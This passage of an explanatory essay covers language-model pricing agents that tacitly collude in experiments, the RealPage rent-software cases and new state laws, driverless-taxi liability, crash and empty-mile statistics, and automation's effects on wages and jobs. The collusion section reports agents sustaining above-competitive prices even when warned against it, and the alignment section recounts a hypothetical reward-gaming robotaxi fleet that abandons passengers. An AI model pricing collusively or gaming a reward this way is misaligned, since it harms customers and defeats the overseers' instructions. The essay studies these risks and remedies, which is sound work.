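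The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Garra repeated the original experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of GPT-4, running each wording 21 times for 300 periods and measuring prices over the last 50. With the profit wording, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, though only about 5 per cent went above the monopoly price. With the other wording, 29 per cent ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. The experiment replicated the effect of wording, but not the original finding that prices were high regardless of wording.

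### What happens when the sellers differ

In these experiments, both sellers used the same model with the same instructions, which is unlikely in a real market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers one feature at a time. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights are public. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a long or short period, and they gave some agents less information about competitors' past prices.

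| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its competitor, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
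| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the condition derived above. A short-sighted seller has a low d. A seller that cannot see its competitor's prices has a long k, because it must infer a price cut from its own falling sales. The price holds only if every seller finds it worthwhile to maintain, so the least patient or worst informed seller can bring it down.

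Keppo and colleagues conclude that variety among sellers makes collusion fragile, and they suggest policies that promote a diversity of algorithms. The fall from 22 to 10 per cent is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Two short-sighted agents did not raise the price at all, so a mixed pair ended up about halfway between the two uniform pairs. This would be expected if each seller's patience affected the price separately and the mismatch had no extra effect. The results with Q-learning programs are better evidence that a mismatch matters, because pairs of such programs can collude with each other.

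In October 2026, Lee tested a different kind of variety, the kind that arises when firms buy from different AI companies. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. All received the same instructions and the same data. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each: four with a single model, six with two firms on each of two models, and one with all four. The measure of collusion was

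(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. With four sellers, each firm earned 0.08 under competition and 0.20 under monopoly pricing. A firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would earn 0.34. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.54 for that cut, so fairly patient firms that react in the next period can sustain the monopoly price.

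The extent of collusion varied by model. Markets with only Claude reached 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, those with only Gemini 72 per cent, and those with only DeepSeek 24 per cent. Markets with only GPT reached none of it, but customers did not benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Mixing models did not significantly change collusion on average. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive, while adding Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, made them less so. Of the mixed markets, only the one with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

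Lee's finding and that of Keppo and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. Keppo's team weakened collusion when they changed a seller's patience, its data or its whole method of learning, but not when they changed only the size of the model. Lee changed only the model. Encouraging firms to buy from different vendors might therefore achieve little if all the products tracked competitors closely and aimed at long-run profit. However, Lee used small models with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so the ranking may not carry over to stronger versions.

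Bichler and colleagues, also in October 2026, kept the task the same and changed how the model was connected to the market. Their sellers offered identical products, and the cheaper seller took every customer. Ordinary learning programs mostly drove prices down to near cost, although some took millions of periods to do so. The main exception was a method called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself.

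Whether language models kept prices high depended on the set-up. Agents that were given the raw history of their competitor's prices and posted a new price every period could keep prices high. In a cheaper set-up, the model received only a summary of its own past profits. Every 25 periods it set probabilities for different prices, and a program drew prices from them. Two agents of this kind moved towards the competitive price. Bichler's team therefore warns that auditors who examine only the prompt and the model will miss part of what determines the price.

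### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), examined German petrol stations, many of which had begun using pricing software. Lee reports that in places with two competing firms, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

This pattern is hard to explain unless the programs affected each other. If the software had only predicted demand better or saved the owner work, a single adopter should have earned more as well. However, owners chose whether to adopt, and how the programs reached higher margins cannot be inferred from the margins themselves. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts. They may instead have followed fixed rules, since the formula implies that responding fast enough would by itself make undercutting unprofitable.

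In other research on real markets, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that all sellers charge more when some can change prices faster than others, and Musolff (2022) found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. There is no comparable field evidence on language models yet. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced much public data.

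### RealPage and the shared pool of data

The largest legal fight over pricing software concerns a simpler mechanism. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. The Justice Department alleged that the programs relied on confidential information that competing landlords had shared, and included features designed to limit rent decreases. RealPage also hosted meetings where the landlords' managers exchanged such information.

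Antitrust law had a category for this before software existed, the "hub-and-spoke" cartel, in which a central manager makes a separate agreement with each member and the members need not speak to one another. Hovenkamp compares pricing programs with the printed price reports that American industries circulated a century ago. The Supreme Court found one such exchange unlawful in 1921 and another lawful in 1925. Sharing information can help a market work, and Hovenkamp would not treat it by itself as price fixing. In his view, it becomes price fixing when each seller commits to charging the recommended price.

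The Justice Department argued that landlords entered into unlawful agreements when they licensed software that RealPage trained and ran on their shared data, understanding that it was likely to align their prices. This theory doesn't require a promise to follow the software's recommendations, which matters because a landlord can accept most of them without making one.

Sharing confidential data also shortens the delay in the formula. Anyone can look up a building's advertised rent, but not the free month its manager offers to fill an empty flat. Without shared data, a landlord can give such discounts for a long time before competitors find out. A program that uses everyone's signed leases and occupancy figures can account for the discounts in its next recommendation.

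Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential information when its software generates a rent. It may train its models on such information only if the data are at least 12 months old and no longer come from active leases. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited price decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that live pricing may still draw on a landlord's own records and public information. A 12-month delay was long enough to make collusion fail in the worked example, but the settlement's 12-month rule for training data reflects the usual length of a lease.

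The government has also pursued the landlords. A judge approved its settlement with the property manager Greystar on 2 March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In July the Justice Department proposed terms for another manager, Willow Bridge. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge's own software from using other companies' confidential data of any age, even in training. Programs bought from others could not have built-in rent floors or reward Willow Bridge for accepting recommendations. The company could still use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage settlement.

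Renters began suing RealPage and landlords in late 2022. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved class settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they broke the law. The attorneys general of Washington, D.C., and four states can still seek fines and injunctions but not compensation for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

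Other courts have disagreed about similar software. In *Gibson*, a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used a common pricing program. The hotels could ignore the recommendations, but they usually followed them, and the program had an "autopilot" feature that posted prices automatically. Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong. According to the law firm Davis Polk, judges have also split on whether to treat such arrangements as illegal in themselves or to weigh their effects on the market.

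### The California and New York laws

Two states changed their laws in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, which applies to every industry, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as technology that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The bill prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also prohibits users and distributors from coercing another person into adopting the recommended price, even without a conspiracy.

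The bill's most important provision may be its least technical one, which lowers what plaintiffs in California must allege in any collusion claim, whether or not software was involved. They need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that competitors acted independently.

Hovenkamp expects the California law would have reversed the outcome in *Gibson*. That is not obvious, because the hotels were free to reject the recommendations and the new prohibition requires coercion, which the statute does not define. The law's easier pleading standard would probably have helped the plaintiffs more than the prohibition.

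An early test began in June 2026, when drivers sued petrol companies that use a pricing program called Kalibrate. The complaint alleges that the program discourages stations from pricing below their competitors and has a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all stations in an area raise prices together, according to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026). If the drivers could prove this, the case would resemble RealPage's, with sellers handing their data to a central intermediary.

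New York's law covers only rented housing but goes further there. According to Davis Polk's summary, it treats a landlord's use of an algorithmic pricing program's recommendations to set rents or other lease terms as an unlawful agreement, so a court would not need to find that the landlord promised anyone anything. The law took effect in December 2025 and was the first such state ban, according to Multifamily Dive, although several cities already had their own.

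The breadth of New York's law also made it easier to challenge in court. RealPage sued before the law took effect, arguing that a ban on lawful advice and analysis violates the constitutional right to free speech, according to Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). In January 2026, New York asked the court to dismiss the case, and RealPage opposed that request in February. If RealPage won, other states could find it harder to ban pricing software outright and might have to rely on rules about data or coercion.

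### When no one agreed to anything

None of these rules clearly covers agents that learn on their own to keep prices high. The agents in the study by Fish and colleagues used only their own results and their competitors' posted prices, which the RealPage settlement would allow because it permits public information. Keppo and colleagues weakened collusion by limiting what one agent could see of its competitor's past prices, but the settlement leaves advertised rents visible to everyone. Their experiment therefore supports the government's remedy less than they suggest.

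California's law probably does not help either. Two shops that each rented an agent, without coercion or contact between them, would not have broken either of its prohibitions. If they used different programs, they might not even have a "common" algorithm. New York's law does not depend on what landlords said to one another, so it could cover such agents, but only for rents and only if the agents count as algorithmic pricing software.

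Hovenkamp holds that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do. A reader commenting on his essay asked about firms that only tell their agents to maximise profit, and whose agents then learn that competing on price is unprofitable. Under Hovenkamp's account of the law, these firms seem to be in the same position as the two station owners, whose conduct the law has never covered. Each agent is directly aligned, since it does what its firm asked, and customers pay the higher prices.

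Software, however, weakens the old practical argument for leaving tacit collusion alone. A judge cannot sensibly order a fuel station owner to ignore the prices posted across the road, but a regulator could forbid a firm to feed its competitors' price history into a program. The regulator could also test the program before use by simulating a competitor's sudden price cut and checking whether the program punishes it. The results of Bichler and colleagues suggest that changing the data a pricing program receives can lower prices. However, a firm that cannot see competitors' prices may also be slow to match a genuine bargain. Firms have little reason to make the change voluntarily, because the collusive design earns them more.

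Telling an agent not to collude would be easier, but the evidence that this works is poor. When Garra added a warning to the prompt, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tried a written prohibition in a market where agents chose quantities. Lee reports that the prohibition did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

Garra also tested two remedies that leave the prompt unchanged. The first deducted expected damages from an agent's profits, with larger deductions for higher prices and longer periods of overcharging. This brought prices close to the competitive level and left no significant difference between the two wordings. The second remedy, adding a third seller that set random prices, lowered prices even more. These were small experiments with one model, but they suggest that changing incentives can reduce overcharging when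 instructions do not.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the damages needed. If damages reduce only the collusive profit of 15 and the delay is one month, that profit would have to fall below 10.6 before a firm gained by cutting its price. Expected damages would therefore have to take more than 4.4 of the 5 that collusion adds each month. A small fine, or a large one that firms rarely have to pay, would not make cutting the price worthwhile. Damages of any size would also need a legal basis, which antitrust law does not currently provide when firms have made no agreement.

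A legislature that wanted to provide a remedy for overcharges would have to decide which firm should pay. In Lee's mixed markets, where competing firms used different models, Gemini set the high price and seldom responded when others undercut it. DeepSeek priced slightly below Gemini and earned the most. If liability depended on who raised the price, the firm using Gemini would pay damages for an overcharge from which the firm using DeepSeek had profited more.

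## Driverless taxis: crashes, traffic and drivers' jobs

When a driverless taxi hits someone, the law also has to settle which company pays. Automation has changed the problems of crashes, traffic and drivers' jobs to very different degrees.

The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by November 2026 was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo also plans to enter ten other countries, including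 England and Japan (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In China, the technology company Baidu runs a similar service called Apollo Go.

### Who answers for a crash or a traffic offence

A human driver is the first person held legally responsible for how a car is driven. Police ticket the driver for running a red light. Someone the driver injures usually has to show that the driver was careless, and then the driver's insurer pays. The carmaker is liable mainly if the car was defective.

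The law still holds drivers responsible when they use driver assistance. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and brake, but a human must stay alert and ready to take over, which people do badly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising such a system is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust it too much.

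Courts can divide the blame for a crash between the driver and the carmaker. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal.

Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they need no human supervision within set areas and weather conditions. An injured person can still sue the company that built or runs the car. Traffic police found it harder to ticket the cars, because California's vehicle code tied citations for moving violations to a human driver and officers read it literally, according to Wheelfront.

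Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving put people in danger, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The notice carries no fine. The DMV investigates, and if the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

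Fines, like notices without fines, may not deter a large fleet much. Waymo has always received parking tickets, because they are issued to the car and not to a driver. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that the company paid San Francisco $957,008 for 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, about $115 each. It received almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. The fleet was growing, so the tickets may have had some effect, but they did not stop the illegal parking.

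Waymo reacted much faster when the DMV used its power over permits. On 11 November 2026 the department barred the company from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The restriction covers both driverless testing and the commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Within days Waymo also stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

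Britain instead names the responsible company in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat while the car drives itself, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. A licensed operator must oversee any journey without a user-in-charge, such as one in a driverless taxi.

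If a car runs a red light, the Act lets the regulator order the company to correct the fault, fine it, or suspend the authorisation, rather than simply prosecuting the company as if it were the driver. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays an injured victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim need not prove that the software was defective.

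Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

Britain and California both move responsibility from the person in the car to a company that can change the software in every car. Crashes are therefore an AI problem by the remedy test, more clearly than problems in the courtroom, where a judge decides how to use the software's output.

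### How often driverless cars crash

The best independent comparison of crashes by driverless taxis and human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The two were hard to compare mainly because companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes.

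The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads or with a person driving, and events that were not crashes, which left 736. They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which gave a total of 159 crashes. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the comparison covers 64 crashes of its driverless cars over about 50 million miles.

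Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

The result depends on which incidents the researchers chose to count. They excluded 308 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. If they had counted all 372, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance, so the true rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents, or 45 per cent. That seems unlikely, since most of the 308 were very minor.

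The absence of deaths in the data is weaker evidence of safety. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of about 0.022 per million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance (e^−1.1 ≈ 0.33).

Newer figures come from Waymo and cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent lower than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. It raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments are reasonable but large. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and found 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate would still be 55 per cent below that figure, though it covers earlier years and fewer cities.

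Both comparisons exclude freeways, where the DMV found an "imminent hazard" in November, and neither applies to other companies. They also compare Waymo with actual drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. The British Act sets a higher standard. It requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which a car could fail to be even if it crashes less than the average driver.

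### Congestion and empty trips

Kovarik used ride-hailing as an example of a problem that automation leaves much the same. He wrote that it makes little difference to someone studying the efficiency of Uber's taxi service whether the cars drive themselves. In both cases, an app decides where the cars go, and a car takes up the same amount of road.

Empty trips are a good test of the claim because any taxi has to reach its next passenger. If a share e of a fleet's miles carries no passenger, each mile of passenger travel requires

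1 / (1 − e)

miles of driving. According to Hubbard, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. Each passenger mile therefore required 1.92 miles of driving, up from 1.70. For ride-hailing with human drivers, the California Air Resources Board estimated an empty share of about 39 per cent in 2018, which gives 1.64.

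By these figures, the driverless service was only slightly worse than the human one in the spring but clearly worse by the autumn. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into position for new areas. Either could also happen at a company with human drivers.

A company without drivers does, however, have a stronger incentive to keep empty cars moving. In an invented example, an extra empty mile earns 60 cents in fares by shortening customers' waits, and costs 30 cents in energy and wear and 80 cents in the driver's time. A driver who bears those costs will park or go home. A company without drivers pays only the 30 cents, so it keeps the car moving. An app company that pays drivers only for trips has a weaker version of this incentive. It gains from having many drivers waiting nearby, but they eventually give up.

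Nobody in either service pays for the delay that an empty car causes to others. A city can correct this externality by charging per mile, at the same rate with or without a driver. Kovarik's claim therefore holds up well for congestion. Removing the driver changes the numbers, probably for the worse, but a transport economist can use the same methods and recommend the same remedy.

Accounting for empty miles also shrinks Waymo's safety advantage over private cars, from 68 to about 39 per cent. Waymo has 1.28 crashes per million miles driven, but it drives 1.92 miles for each passenger mile, so it has about 2.5 crashes per million passenger miles. The human figure stays close to 4.06, because most of those cars are private and carry at least their driver. This estimate is rough because it combines crashes from 2021 to 2024 with trips from 2026, but it shows why Teoh and colleagues caution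 that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of driverless taxis.

### Faults that affect a whole fleet

On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go taxis in Wuhan, China, stopped working at about the same time. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because the doors would not open or they were afraid of the traffic outside, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which cites the city's traffic police.

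Average efficiency can hide the risk of a fault that stops many cars at once. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in a given hour. If the cars fail independently, the expected number of stopped cars is 0.1, with a variance of about 0.1. If a shared fault with the same probability stops all 100, the expected number is still 0.1, but the variance is 100 times larger. This matters because 100 stopped cars can block a district, whereas other drivers can steer around one.

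A fault in shared software is more dangerous when the software also does the driving. Human-driven services share some software too. If Uber's app failed, all its drivers would lose their bookings at once, but they could still pull over and let their passengers out.

Remote staff can become a bottleneck when many cars fail together. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 73 times an hour. If 100 cars needed help in the same minute, the staff would have more cars to assist in that minute than they normally have in an hour.

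Some failures that involve many cars are not caused by software. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Human drivers can run out of charge too, but a driver who sees the battery falling can choose to leave early.

Shared software can also send cars to the wrong place, as in Waymo's trouble with construction zones. The DMV's general restriction made sense because thousands of cars used the same driving program, so the repeated error was good evidence about the rest of the fleet. A regulator would not ban all human taxi drivers from the freeway if several had driven into roadworks.

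Central control also provides a remedy, because a company can order all its cars out of an area at once. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local officials declare an emergency zone electronically. Companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. No dispatcher could be sure of moving hundreds of taxi drivers that quickly. But a false message or a mistake in drawing the zone could misdirect the cars just as fast. Kovarik's claim does not hold here, because preventing such faults requires changes to the driving software and the systems that control it.

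### Drivers' jobs and the definition of alignment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, used drivers' jobs to argue that the usual idea of AI alignment is too broad. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are leaders of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In the paper's example, designers train a driving program to be safe, useful and comfortable. Millions of robotic cars then perform exactly as designed, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. The paper calls this "not an AI issue but a butterfly effect" of automation, like the unrest that other technologies can cause.

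Their reconstruction of the usual definition has three parts:

1. A verifier examines a whole sequence of states of the world and marks it 1 if it is acceptable to people and 0 if it is catastrophic.
2. A program's behaviour, or policy, makes some sequences more likely than others. The resulting distribution is aligned if the chance of an acceptable sequence is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated risk.
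3. The goal that the designers gave the program is aligned if every policy that comes within ε of the best possible score produces an aligned distribution.

If δ is 1 per cent and mass deployment of robotic cars carries a 5 per cent chance of serious unrest, the probability of an acceptable sequence is at most 95 per cent. The definition requires at least 99 per cent, so the driving goal counts as misaligned. This is true even if no car does anything its designers would regret, because the verifier evaluates everything that happens in the world, regardless of how it came about.

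The definition also contains no comparison with what would have happened otherwise, a defect that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not discuss. If a country already had a 5 per cent chance of unrest for unrelated reasons, even a program that did nothing would fail to meet it.

They propose separating "strategic" misalignment, in which a program changes the world in pursuit of its goal while it is still learning, from "agnostic" misalignment, in which harm follows later as a side effect. Their example of a strategic failure is a fleet that learns on real roads. The reward penalises crashes, jerky movement and driving below the speed limit, but the designers forgot to include passengers. One day all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off smoothly at the speed limit, collecting nearly the maximum reward. Engineers would have to fix that failure, but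 they could not restore taxi drivers' jobs by changing how the cars drive.

Under their definition, a learner is non-strategic if it trains in a simulator and its final policy is aligned there. A person can check the policy's alignment by sampling simulated sequences. If 300 all look acceptable, then with 95 per cent confidence no more than 1 per cent of the simulated outcomes are bad. But a driving simulator models roads and pedestrians but not drivers' incomes, so unrest could never appear in the sample. If the designers added a labour market, the same cars could fail the same check. The boundary between an AI problem and a side effect therefore depends partly on what the designers chose to model.

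The best reply to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is that, although tractors and looms also put people out of work, an effect of the same kind can still differ in speed, breadth and available remedies. Speed matters because some people leave their jobs each year anyway. If 10 per cent of drivers retire or move on in a year, a 5 per cent fall in demand for human drivers that year need not put anyone out of work, but a 30 per cent fall would put a fifth of drivers out of work. Demand could fall quickly because a company can copy a trained driving program into a new car at almost no cost, while each human driver has to learn separately.

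The argument from speed is stronger for office jobs than for driving, though. Waymo's plan to go from 4,000 to 20,000 cars in 14 months would mean doubling its fleet about every six months, but its California rides in September 2026 were only 50 per cent above those of a year earlier. Each new car also has to be built in a factory and needs a charger and a permit. Software that replaces work done entirely on a computer faces none of these limits.

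The range of jobs that AI automates may matter more to a driver looking for other work. When cars replaced horse-drawn carriages, a coachman could learn to drive a car. If AI took over delivery, warehouse and call-centre work at the same time as taxis, a driver would have fewer jobs to move into. No single driverless taxi company would cause this, and finding out whether it is happening requires evidence on employment across the economy.

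Some remedies for job losses are easier to apply to a few large taxi fleets than they were to thousands of farms buying tractors. California's new rules already require companies to report their mileage and let the DMV limit fleet sizes, though only for public safety. A legislature could extend those limits to protect employment, or tax driverless miles and use the money to support displaced drivers. Limiting fleets would delay any safety benefit the cars bring, so the tax seems better. Neither measure would require changing the driving software.

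## Jobs, wages and tax revenue

Whether a displaced driver can find other work depends on how automation affects the overall demand for labour. Economists usually study this with a task model, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) traces the standard version to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who separated three effects. Machines displace people from some tasks. They also make production cheaper, which raises demand for people to do the remaining tasks. New tasks for people may also appear, as programming did after the computer.

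### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

A small invented economy shows how these effects combine. Suppose buyers divide their spending equally among all tasks. Machines do a share a of the tasks and people do the rest. There are k machines for each worker, and a machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do. Output per worker is then

(k / a)^a × (1 / (1 − a))^(1 − a),

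and workers receive a share 1 − a of it. That share is the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. With ten machines per worker, the formula gives:

| Tasks done by machines | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.92 | 60% | 2.95 |
| 50% | 6.32 | 50% | 3.16 |
| 70% | 9.23 | 30% | 2.77 |
| 90% | 10.99 | 10% | 1.10 |

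Increasing automation from 40 to 50 per cent raises the wage, because output grows by 28 per cent, which more than makes up for workers receiving a smaller share of it. Increasing automation further, to 90 per cent, cuts the wage to about a third of its level at 50 per cent, although output keeps growing.

The wage starts to fall because each further step of automation saves less. When machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, renting a machine costs 0.20, while the worker it replaces earns 2.95. At 90 per cent, the machine costs 0.99 and the worker earns 1.10. Automating another task then still displaces workers but barely lowers the cost of production.

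More investment delays the fall in wages. With twenty machines per worker, the wage at 70 per cent automation would be 4.50, well above where it started, but at 90 per cent it would still fall to 2.05. New tasks for people counteract automation. If they reduced automation from 70 to 60 per cent, the wage in the ten-machine economy would recover to 3.12.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that spending stays equal across tasks. If people cannot do without the remaining human tasks, spending shifts towards them as everything else gets cheaper, and wages can keep rising for much longer. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that some tasks are essential. In its model, labour's share of income settles above zero as long as some of these tasks need people. If AI can do all of them, labour's share falls to zero and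 nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. If a machine can do someone's whole job, that person earns only what the machine costs.

Wages need not fall when labor's share of output falls, since a small share of a much larger output can still be a good income. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) points out that total earnings could rise or fall.

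### What the employment figures can attribute to AI

The most detailed evidence so far comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, a rating of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks. As Ruan stresses, exposure measures what is technically possible, and firms may not act on it.

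The study found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, against 6 per cent for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

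The 19 per cent is a gap between employment in more exposed and less exposed jobs, not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. A graduate who takes a less exposed job because nobody is hiring in the exposed one widens the gap twice, since the exposed job has one fewer worker and the less exposed job has one more. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent, though employment grew in every older group.

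The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. A study of layoffs would therefore have missed most of the change.

Education is the main difficulty in blaming AI. Using firms with data back to 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap shrank to 9 points after they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn from textbooks, it will hurt occupations with many recent graduates, and adjusting for education will remove part of AI's effect.

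The best evidence that AI played a role in the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude show whether users in an occupation mostly hand tasks over to the model or work through them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly worked with the model. Interest rates would not obviously explain that difference.

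Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, and the gap has widened since, but one of the main doubts remains, which is that exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and note that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

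In a survey of about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that the net effect on jobs is still uncertain. It says that the employment of young workers appears to be slowing, possibly because of AI, but that firms also sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies that have other causes. Counting the layoffs that employers attribute to AI would therefore not be enough to determine its net effect.

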